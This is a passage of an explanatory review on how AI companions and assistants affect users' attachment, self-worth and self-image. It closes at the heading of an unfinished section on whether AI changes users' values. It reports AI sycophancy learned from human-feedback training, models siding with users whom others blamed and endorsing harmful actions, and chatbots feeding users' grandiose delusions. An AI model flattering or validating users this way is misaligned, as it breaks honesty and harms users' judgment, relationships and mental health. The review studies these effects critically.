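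Some researchers already think a bond with an AI can count as attachment. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of the field, cites work in which Replika, a companion chatbot, evoked attachment behaviours similar to those between people. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, reports a study in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But feeling close to an AI doesn't show that it serves the four functions of attachment, because people can feel very close to a friend they would never call in a crisis.

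The trial by Kirk and colleagues covers about half of the definition. It measured separation distress directly and showed that an AI's behaviour can increase it. Its evidence for proximity seeking is participants' reports that they wanted to talk with the AI between sessions and intended to use AI companions later. Because the sessions were scheduled, the trial couldn't show whether participants turned to the AI when something went wrong, and none of its main measures assessed anything like a secure base. Blaked missed Charlotte whenever he left the screen, but he too described little that resembles a secure base.

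### Is it addiction?

Addiction requires different evidence from attachment, because a person can be deeply attached to someone without losing control. Researchers often look for six components. The activity dominates the person's thinking (salience), and they use it to change their mood. They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It causes conflict with other people or other parts of their life, and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse). Stricter researchers put most weight on loss of control and real harm, since a keen gardener could meet several of the other criteria.

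*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbot addiction is real. The researchers studied 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were, and judged the posts against the six components of addiction. The three main patterns were escaping into role-play, treating the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and endlessly seeking information. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, an article from the university where Shen works, calls this the first strong case for AI addiction. The study is good evidence that some people experience their use as out of control, but nobody examined the people who wrote the posts or checked how they were coping.

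*People are not becoming “AIholic”* takes the opposite view. It notes that researchers have built at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating intensive or habitual use as an illness. The worry is that such scales can count a habit as a symptom. For instance, people who can't stop using a chatbot and people who simply find it helpful would both say yes if asked whether they use it to feel better.

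This confusion is common in the research. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviewed eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI and found that five had used addiction frameworks to study questions of attachment. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of AI use and dependence and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six, though a single reviewer made all of these judgments.

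The steering-vector trial provides weaker evidence of meeting the criteria for addiction than its terms "liking" and "wanting" might suggest. The conversations were scheduled and lasted five to ten minutes, so participants had no chance to lose control of their use. Ten minutes a day was unlikely to displace work or friends. The health questionnaires found no harm, so the trial couldn't show whether people would continue despite it.

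Kirk and colleagues point out that stronger doses usually deepen addiction, whereas people resisted the most relationship-seeking model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the λ setting is more like the strength of a drink than the number of drinks, and many heavy drinkers prefer beer to spirits. The trial did not let people choose how long to talk, and that is the kind of dose that matters most for those who chat all day.

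That leaves the split between wanting and liking, which would be an early warning if it kept growing. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes judging the strength of an attachment separately from whether the person can pause or adjust their use, and from any lasting distress or damage to sleep, duties and relationships. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that some users feel close to a companion and grieve when an update changes it. Someone can do both and otherwise live as before. The trial measured the strength of the bond well, but its last measurements came on the day participants lost access to the AI, so they don't show how long the sadness lasted.

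## Does talking with an AI that outperforms you lower your self-worth?

Most people mind being outdone by a friend more than by a stranger, at least at something they care about. Being outperformed by an AI might therefore hurt someone who has grown attached to it more than someone who only uses it to fix spreadsheets. The fear is that hours of conversation with something that reasons faster and writes better will leave a person feeling stupid, and eventually worthless. Psychologists have spent seventy years studying how people compare themselves with one another, and a few have begun to study how people compare themselves with machines.

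### When someone else's success hurts

In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people need to know how good their abilities are, and compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. For example, a runner can time himself with a stopwatch, but someone who wonders whether he tells a good story has to compare himself with his friends.

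When you compare yourself with someone better, you may mainly notice the gap between you, which makes your own ability look poor. Psychologists call this contrast. The comparison can also lead to assimilation, in which you see the other person as a sign of what you could become and pick up some of their methods. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* that contrast is more likely when the skill is important to you or the gap looks hard to close.

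In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model (1988), another person's talent affects how you feel about yourself more when you are close to them. A close friend's brilliance at a skill that means little to you makes you feel better about yourself, which is why people like to mention a cousin who plays for the national team. If the skill is central to your identity, the same brilliance makes you feel worse. A stranger's talent has little effect in either case.

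Tesser and Smith (1980) tested part of this idea with a word-guessing game in which men chose clues for a friend and for strangers. The men gave their friends easier clues when told it was just a game, but tended to help the strangers more when told it measured important abilities.

Suppose that a novelist and an accountant both talk every day with an AI that writes better than they do. Tesser's model predicts:

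| | The AI feels like a friend | The AI feels like a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist, whose identity rests on her writing | Large loss of self-worth | Small loss |
| Accountant, who writes only emails and reports | Some gain from the association | Little change |

The model also predicts that the novelist might protect her self-worth by talking with the AI less, working harder on her prose, deciding that the AI's writing is hollow, or deciding that plot matters more to her than style. The last of these keeps her self-worth intact by changing what she values, so an unwelcome comparison could shift someone's priorities without changing their score on a self-esteem questionnaire.

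The accountant's gain is doubtful when the friend is an AI. Anyone can open the same chatbot, so knowing it brings little glory, unlike having a cousin on the national team. An AI's abilities are also unusually broad. The accountant can comfort herself that a human friend who writes beautifully probably knows less about tax than she does. An AI may be better than she is at both writing and tax, which leaves her fewer skills to take comfort in.

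### Is an AI someone to compare yourself with?

Festinger thought that people compare themselves less with others as the difference in ability grows. For example, a beginner at chess does not compare himself with the masters. If that applies to machines, an AI slightly better than you would be the most painful kind, and a vastly better one might bother you no more than a calculator does.

But a chatbot resembles a person in ways that a calculator doesn't. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, argue that people see AI as similar enough to compare themselves with, because it converses, seems to think, and produces jokes and stories, which only humans used to do. People also believe they see its work often. In a survey for the paper, 150 social media users estimated that AI had made 29% of the humour and 42% of the visual art they saw there.

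An experiment in *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, suggests that people can treat an AI as a rival. The researchers asked 797 people to imagine they had just finished a poker tournament. Some read that they had done as well as their human or AI opponent, and others that they had done worse. Participants then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated to poker.

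Overall, people preferred the AI to the human as a colleague. But those who had lost to the AI trusted it much less than those who had drawn with it. They rated its goodwill, integrity and even its competence lower, although it had just beaten them. People often judge a rival this way, though it makes little sense as an assessment of a machine. The novelist reacted similarly in deciding that the AI's writing is hollow.

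HIIG attributes the loss of trust to envy, self-doubt or threatened self-esteem, but all the results it reports are about how participants saw the AI, not themselves. Participants also only imagined losing, at a game many of them may not care about. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people compare themselves with an AI than that the comparison lowers their self-worth. People also don't always make the comparison. For example, blaked admired Charlotte's quick answers, and nothing in his post shows that he thought himself slow.

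### Losing to an AI

An experiment described in OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI* measured how people saw themselves after a loss. Participants played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI. They then saw a message that they had won or lost, along with invented times for both players. Finally, they answered questions about their self-efficacy, both for this kind of task and in general, and about their sense of agency, which is the feeling that you control your actions and can get the results you want.

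| Measure | Average after winning | Average after losing | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy for the task | 3.63 | 3.30 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 3.73 | 3.80 | No |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 | No |

The difference in sense of agency was fairly large (d = 0.59). A randomly chosen winner would report a stronger sense of agency than a randomly chosen loser about 66% of the time. Losers were also less confident in their ability at this kind of puzzle, but their average rating of their general ability was slightly higher than the winners'.

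So the damage was mostly limited to how people saw their ability at the task, as one would expect. A person's belief that she can generally cope rests on years of experience at work and at home, and losing one puzzle game barely changes it. Self-esteem is even less closely tied to the game. Under Tesser's model, the loss should also matter only to people who care about visual puzzles, and most of the participants probably did not.

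OwnYourAI, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, does not report the number of participants. Everyone played against an AI, so it is unclear whether losing to another person would have had the same effect. Everyone also either won or lost, so some of the difference may come from winners feeling unusually good. The researchers suggest that a weaker sense of agency and lower self-efficacy in turn make people more anxious about AI. They base this on a correlation among the participants, and losing did not detectably raise anxiety overall.

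Losing to an AI can also motivate people. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes a 2020 study by the psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand, who had about 75 students in each experiment compete against an "artificial agent". The agent was a recorded video of a pulsating blob in the corner of the screen. The students solved 24 intelligence-test problems that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers then showed one group invented scores in which the agent had beaten the students, showed another group invented scores in which it had done worse, and gave a third group no scores.

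In the second half of the test, students who believed they were losing got no more answers right than the other two groups, but they needed less time for each correct one. Spatola and Normand think that a machine's score works like the high score in a video game, because you can try to beat it but learn little from it about your standing among people. Some students felt threatened by the agent, and they were more likely to believe that such systems could improve and would pull further ahead. That was a guess in 2020, but anyone who has used chatbots for the past few years has watched it happen, so the threatened minority might be larger today.

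Both experiments ended soon after the loss, and repeated defeat may feel different. Futurism's *New Research* reports on a study in which people found it demoralising to lose to a robot repeatedly, and one participant described feeling "very stressed". But the robot in that study was an opponent, which a companion or an assistant usually isn't.

### When AI work makes people more confident

Reich and Teeny found that AI can raise people's confidence. In each of their first five experiments, they showed about 400 people the same piece of creative work. They told some that an AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have made something better.

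| Work shown | Confidence if "made by AI" | Confidence if "made by a person" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |

The poem was by Robert Frost, one of the most admired American poets, and people were more confident that they could outdo its author when they thought a chatbot had written it.

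This confidence affected what people did. Of those who thought an AI had written the short story, 23.5% chose to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it. But they don't seem to have become better at creative work. In the caption experiment, everyone then wrote a caption. Three research assistants who did not know which label each writer had seen rated the two groups' captions about equally funny, with low averages of 1.92 and 1.98 out of 7.

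Reich and Teeny explain the result as a downward comparison, meaning a comparison with someone worse. Participants rated the supposed AI a weaker writer, artist or humorist than the supposed person, and those who thought less of the author tended to be more confident in themselves. A further experiment with 802 people tested this explanation by adding a type of writing that people expect AI to do well. Participants read either the short story, which was about rain, or a paragraph of facts about rain. The AI label raised confidence among those who read the story. For the factual paragraph, participants considered the AI and the person about equally able, and the label made no difference to their confidence, with averages of 3.05 and 3.03.

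There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, asking people whether they could do better than an author partly measures what they think of the author. When participants rated how funny their own captions were, the AI label still raised their ratings, but the effect was about half as large (d of 0.22, compared with 0.45). Second, the main experiments always compared an AI's work with a person's and had no group that saw the work without an author's name. We therefore can't tell whether a chatbot's poem makes people more confident or just doesn't discourage them the way another person's poem does.

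These findings seem to conflict with the superhuman-AI experiment because people in that experiment saw on screen that the AI had beaten them. Reich and Teeny let people judge for themselves, and most assumed that an AI has little talent for jokes and stories. People's beliefs about an AI's ability seem to matter more than its actual ability.

These beliefs may not last, because AI has improved enormously since Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. It is reasonable to infer that the boost to confidence will shrink as people come to see AI as better than they are at creative work, and that it may eventually reverse, but Reich and Teeny did not test this over time.

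Some of their other results support this. In two more experiments with 800 people each, they described the author as having more or less emotional depth, or as more or less authentic. People were less confident after seeing work by the deeper or more authentic author, and this was equally true for AI and human authors. Another experiment varied how funny a cartoon caption was. A good caption lowered people's confidence by 1.40 points compared with a bad one, while labelling the caption as an AI's raised it by only 0.42 points. The two effects were roughly independent, so a good caption by an "AI" should leave people about one point less confident than a bad caption by a "person". A reliably funny AI could therefore discourage people even if they still think of it as a machine without a sense of humour.

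Other results suggest that a reversal could take a long time. The AI label still raised confidence on average in the experiments on depth and authenticity. In the poem experiment, people who knew AI well or saw a lot of its work were about as confident as those who didn't. Many people see creativity as essentially human, and they may keep believing that AI lacks it well after they can no longer tell its work from a person's.

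### A rival or a helper

Most people who talk with an AI every day use it because it does some things better than they can, not to compete with it. For example, someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to their landlord ends up with a better letter, which may get the boiler fixed.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily users in three countries, found that people mostly felt that using AI made them more capable. Most participants reported more than one of the five kinds of gain the study identified. Some said that talking with an AI helped them understand their emotions more clearly, or find better words to explain them to a partner or a manager. Fewer felt better able to deal with complex systems. One woman, Charmaine, said she had become "quite different" since AI became part of her life.

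The participants use AI every day, presumably because they like what it does for them. Someone who felt stupid using it might have stopped, and so would not be in the study. The researchers also caution that perceived gains may not become real ones. The gains were in what people thought they could do, often with the AI at hand, which is closer to self-efficacy than to self-worth. A man who can explain his feelings only after a chatbot has drafted the message may feel more capable while he has the chatbot, but helpless when it is unavailable.

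A helper can also make a person doubt how much of the result is their own. Wang and Huang, in *To ask is human, to answer divine*, propose that upward comparison with an awe-inspiring AI leads both to self-enhancement and to imposter anxiety, the fear that others will discover you are less able than you seem. The novelist might feel pleased with a chapter that the AI helped her repair, then anxious the same afternoon when a friend praises the one sentence she didn't write.

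People training for work that AI can already partly do also have mixed reactions. Wang and colleagues surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China, who are much more like the novelist than the accountant. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious that it would take their jobs, and this anxiety went with a lower opinion of the value of their profession and training. They were also more motivated to learn to use AI, which went with a higher opinion of both. The contrast and assimilation effects therefore occurred in the same group. The link between comparison and anxiety was stronger among students who saw AI as an obstacle.

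In interviews with 20 of the students, reactions depended on the task and on the standard they used. This is plausible because AI is much better at some of the skills journalism requires than at others. A student may accept that an AI drafts and translates faster than she ever will, and still think that persuading a frightened witness to talk requires a person. If she considers the second skill the core of journalism, the comparison does little harm. Her opinion of her profession is also separate from her opinion of herself. Wang and colleagues do cite earlier research that measured self-esteem. People who more often compared their abilities with AI's felt a greater threat to their identity but also had higher self-esteem. These correlations can't establish causation, and confident people may be more willing to make the comparison.

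*It's better than me*, a survey of 121 adults, found no significant correlation between how often people use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and their performance self-esteem, roughly how good they feel about their abilities. But a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time, so the result doesn't settle much. How often someone uses a chatbot is also a poor guide to how often they compare themselves with it, because a person can use one frequently for tasks like finding recipes without feeling outclassed. The chatbots' flattery may also have offset any effect of comparison.

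### Self-esteem itself

Most of this evidence concerns confidence in a skill. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured overall self-esteem with the Rosenberg scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements such as "At times I think I am no good at all". The participants were 52 university students in Singapore. They spent one week chatting with ChatGPT as a friend, for at least five minutes on each of five evenings, and another week writing a journal instead, in random order.

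Self-esteem averaged 2.63 out of 4 after the week with ChatGPT and 2.72 after the week of journaling. The reported effect size (d = 0.29) is this difference divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in score between the two weeks. Dividing by the standard deviation of the self-esteem scores instead gives about 0.17, which is very small.

The difference may also be a fluke. It only just reached statistical significance, and self-esteem was one of ten aspects of well-being that the researchers included in an exploratory analysis. The other nine, including loneliness, stress and life satisfaction, showed no significant difference. If AI chats and journaling had identical effects and the ten measures were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. A second analysis by Ho and colleagues found that the self-esteem data were about equally likely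 whether or not there was a real difference.

If the difference is real, it's unclear which week caused it. The researchers did not measure self-esteem before the study began, so journaling may have raised it while ChatGPT left it unchanged. They suggest that a supportive chatbot may prompt less reflection than writing to oneself. Comparison with a superior AI is a less likely explanation, because the students had friendly chats about their day and rated AI's intelligence the same after both weeks.

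None of these studies followed anyone's global self-esteem through months of close conversation with an AI that the person considered better than themselves, so the fear that such conversations lower self-worth remains largely untested. One study lasted only five evenings. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the AI flattered people, not how capable it was.

The shorter studies suggest that a general collapse of self-worth is unlikely, since even an outright defeat left people's general self-efficacy intact. They provide much less evidence about people who have built their identity on a skill and feel close to an AI that is better at it (the top left corner of the table). An example is a novelist who confides in a chatbot every night and then watches it improve her best paragraph. The puzzle players had no bond with their opponent and little reason to care about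 the puzzles. The journalism students cared about their skills, but the researchers did not ask how close they felt to the AI.

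## Does constant agreement from an AI change how people see themselves?

An AI that writes better than its user will usually praise her writing. Whether the praise changes how she sees herself depends on how much AIs flatter people and whether people believe it.

### Why AIs flatter

A newly built language model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it write several answers to the same message and ask people which they prefer. They train another model to predict these preferences, then adjust the assistant until its answers get high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

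If people choose the more flattering of two equally useful answers 55% of the time, the rating model picks up this pattern and the assistant learns to flatter, although nobody at the company asked for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' enthusiasm partly to this kind of training. In its example, a user asks a chatbot, "Is it just me, or are films getting longer?" and then asks in a new chat whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times.

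*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings given in the moment miss whatever happens later. Someone who asks an AI whether his angry email to his brother is fair will probably rate a "yes" highly, before his brother has read the email. Some developers also train models on written principles, so they rely less on ratings. But Denton and colleagues point out that these methods also mostly judge one reply at a time.

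### Praise as a mirror

The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley argued in *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902) that people learn who they are from other people's reactions. He called this the looking-glass self. In his account, you imagine how you appear to someone, imagine what they think of it, and feel proud or ashamed as a result. Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* makes a similar argument about AI companions. If friends who laugh at your jokes can convince you that you are funny, a chatbot that always finds you funny might do the same.

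Feedback from an AI seems able to change how people see themselves. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which encouraging feedback from an AI improved people's self-concept, and other research in which criticism from AI tools that assess faces made it worse.

But on Cooley's account, praise should only change your self-image if you think there is a real judgement behind it. Few people feel more handsome after a compliment from a suit salesperson, for example. Many users, however, consider an AI a fairer judge than their friends. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked an AI how to handle conversations with people in their lives. Most said that friends and family tend to support them unconditionally. One participant,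 Kelly, wanted an objective outsider because her female friends would nearly always take her side against a man.

Praise can also fail because it contradicts a person's self-image. According to self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if that view is unflattering. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI that helps people reframe their negative thoughts, uses this theory to explain why users can find it eerie when the AI writes things about them that they don't recognise. If a chatbot praises a woman who is convinced she is a bad mother, she may just conclude that it doesn't know her.

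### How often AIs take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They tested 11 models, listed in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025): GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, three Llama models from Meta, two models from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. Companies have since replaced most of these, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

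The researchers gave the models three sets of messages. The first contained requests for personal advice that people on Reddit or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The third contained statements about doing something harmful, such as lying about when one sent documents.

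| Messages | People who endorsed the user's action | AIs that endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 posts by people the forum had blamed | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | no comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AIs affirming users "49% more often" than humans. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team works, says the figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It must be a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase from 0% can't be calculated. The 87% in the table depends on this interpretation.

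To score the advice requests and the harmful statements, the researchers had GPT-4o sort each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user did, explicitly rejected it, endorsed it only by implication, or did neither. The endorsement rate is then:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit rejections)

The 87% figure leaves out every reply that took no clear position. For a typical model, it covers only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests, less than a third. Cheng and colleagues tried various ways of counting the other replies and report that AIs still endorsed users far more than people did. For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with only a verdict, so the 51% shows whose side they took when forced to choose. A normal reply might have been more balanced.

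Even so, an adviser that clears half of the people whom others blame is biased toward the people it advises. If you think you were equally likely to be right or wrong in a quarrel, and you assume that the AI judges nine cases in ten correctly, its support should make you 90% sure that you were right. But if it actually sides with 90% of people who were right and 51% of people who were wrong, its support should make you only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.51), or about 64%, sure. Someone who mistakes a flattering AI for a neutral one can therefore become much too confident without being vain.

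### Feeling more in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see whether people believe such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

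Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves.

| Experiment | Difference in feeling right when the AI agreed | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
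| Own conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Among people who got a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who got a critical reply.

These are large effects for a single reply or a short chat, but the experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved. The critical AI in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments show that an AI's judgment influences people, but they don't measure how much more certain a flattering AI makes someone than no AI would.

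It is also hard to say who was mistaken in the third experiment, because nobody heard the other side. A person who came away more sure of himself may have been right. The imagined disputes at least had an outside judgement, and the flattering replies moved people away from it.

Replies changed people's judgements about as much when they sounded machine-like as when they sounded warm and human. This suggests that agreement can change people's minds without any warmth, which matters for interpreting the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the warmer models probably also flattered more. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

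People who thought the adviser was objective were more swayed by its agreement, as Cooley's account would predict. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "honest". Its replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why people felt they were in the right.

The people Wan and Hwang interviewed often describe the opposite. One of them, Coco, lost all her money to a scammer and felt hurt when her parents seemed to blame her. The AI suggested that they were worried about her. She later explained her feelings to them and has been more open with them since. Many interviewees had asked the AI to work out what someone else was thinking, which may be why it didn't simply take their side.

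Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in two of the experiments, were about 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. Training models on such ratings will make them more sycophantic.

### Smarter and kinder than average

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring self-image than research on how sure people are that they were right in a quarrel. Its three experiments covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that people who talked with a chatbot that validated their views became more extreme and more certain in them than people in the control conditions. They also rated themselves higher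 on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The conversations were about politics, so approval of people's opinions seems to have improved how they saw themselves more generally. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the ratings as comparisons with the average person, so we can infer something about their accuracy without testing anyone's intelligence. At most half of a population can be above its median, and earlier research has found that most people already place themselves above average on traits like these. If their ratings rise further, the group becomes less accurate overall, even though some members really are unusually clever or kind.

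The increase may not extend to conversations about personal matters, where people perhaps have firmer views of themselves and other sources of feedback. For example, a man whose chatbot praises his patience every day can still learn from his children that he is impatient.

### Drifting towards the AI's personality

An AI could also change someone's self-image without praising them. Friends come to see themselves as more alike over time, and Li and colleagues cite research in which two strangers' views of their own personalities moved closer together during one conversation. Denton and colleagues warn that sustained use of a chatbot can have the same effect without the user noticing. As evidence, they cite the experiment by Li and colleagues, which tested a single conversation averaging nine minutes.

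In that experiment, 92 American adults rated how well 20 traits, 12 positive and 8 negative, described them on a slider from 0% to 100%. They then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half were randomly assigned a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half were given impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

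To find out what the AI's "personality" was, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then measured how far each person was from the AI by adding up the gaps on all the traits:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating of themselves on a trait and a is the AI's, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Among people who had discussed personal topics, the average D fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 percentage points per trait to 19, a small effect (d of about 0.22). Among people who had discussed impersonal topics, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. In the personal group, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

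People who talked longer moved further towards the AI (correlation 0.25). But after the first five minutes, participants chose when to stop, so those who kept talking may have been more open to influence from the start. Participants in the personal group also became slightly more similar to one another, as must happen when everyone moves towards the same point. If the drift accumulates, millions of people who confide in the same model could come to describe themselves more similarly. Li and colleagues think this is possible, but they describe what they measured as a short-term shift.

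A simpler explanation is that participants came out of a pleasant chat thinking slightly better of themselves. GPT-4o presumably credits itself with many good traits and few bad ones, so they would then have described themselves more like the AI even without taking on its personality. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a second chatbot with a less attractive personality, but all participants talked to the same one. The teenagers on Reddit who noticed themselves becoming more like a character they played are more convincing evidence of a change in personality, although they had spent far more time on it and were acting the part themselves.

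### "Is that really me?"

Help from an AI can also make people less sure of who they are. Coco told Wan and Hwang that she isn't very good at communicating but seems to be when she uses AI, and asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether she could keep it up without the AI, and whether people would accept her if they saw what she was really like. Another interviewee worried about losing their uniqueness, since anyone could get the same advice. Maggie sometimes felt as if her partner were dating the AI instead of her.

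This doubt can arise even when people write their messages mostly in their own words. In close relationships, the interviewees generally disliked the AI's wording and took only its ideas about what to say. The doubt resembles the imposter anxiety of someone praised for a chapter that an AI helped to repair, except that here the praise is for being a considerate friend or partner, which may be harder to dismiss.

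Only a few of the 26 interviewees had such doubts. Most said the AI had helped them become more thoughtful and did not feel it threatened their identity. Jimmy, who credits the AI with helping him win his girlfriend, said he had learned from it and could now handle similar situations alone. People who thought the AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned what they needed.

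Users of companion AI also describe benefits. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people from at least eight countries who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words for the AI gave them a clearer sense of who they were. Another valued the AI as "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist. A third person had become more confident and more eager to meet people, but couldn't say whether this came from the "raw affirmation" that AI tends to give or from working through psychological problems with it.

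Eom and Renner recruited all their participants from Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who had a bad experience and left are unlikely to be reading. More importantly, people can feel clearer about themselves without seeing themselves more accurately. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasant feeling of having understood something encourages people to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood it. Osler thinks that chatbots can help people explore the stories they tell about their lives, but that people may defer to the chatbot's version or end up with a story detached from reality. For instance, a man about to lose his job for missing deadlines might come to believe that he has outgrown it.

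### When agreement feeds delusions

In rare cases, people come to believe that they have made a world-changing discovery or have a special mission, and a chatbot agrees. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations of this kind and found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot compared the user's idea to the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots typically rephrased and extended something the user had said and called it unique, and they sometimes dismissed evidence against it. Researchers have also found grandiose identities in conversations with Claude. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway,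 so it doesn't measure how often an AI reinforces a delusion.

It is still unclear whether the AI causes such beliefs or amplifies them. The chatbots usually expanded on something the user had brought up, which fits amplification, but the logs can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into such beliefs. The person has a hunch, the AI agrees, the person becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the AI agrees again. This suggests that, in principle, people can develop these beliefs without being mentally ill. The model is little help in estimating how often this happens to healthy people, because most of them also have friends who would dismiss the idea.

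### How self-worth can rise and fall

*Rewriting the Self* points out that a sycophantic AI would also go along with a user's negative thoughts. Someone who writes every evening about his brilliant business plan may therefore come to think more of himself, while the AI may sympathetically agree with someone who writes that he ruins every friendship. People also differ in how much weight they give to an AI's opinion. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who already viewed AI favourably. Average self-worth may hardly change if it rises for some users and falls for others.

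Both can also happen to the same person, because people judge themselves on more than one thing. After a year of asking an AI about every quarrel with his wife, a man might be surer than ever that he is usually right, but doubt that he could get through a difficult conversation without help. He could still give the same answers on a self-esteem questionnaire as a year earlier.

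## Can an AI change what its user values and decides?

A man who asks an AI about every quarrel with his wife may one day ask it whether to leave her. Suppose it says yes, and he leaves. The conversation may have shown him something true about the marriage that gave him a good reason to change his mind. He may have been unsure and taken the AI's advice as he would a doctor's. Or he may have left because the AI kept telling him he deserved better, even though he still believes that couples should try to repair a marriage before ending it.

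Acting against values he still holds is clearly a harm. Changing his mind or taking advice could also turn out badly, but an AI's involvement doesn't make either of them a distortion. An onlooker would struggle to tell which of the three had happened, because in each case he asked, the AI answered, and he left. Blaked's plan to rebuild Charlotte is easier to judge, because he later called the idea behind it absurd.

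### Deference and distortion

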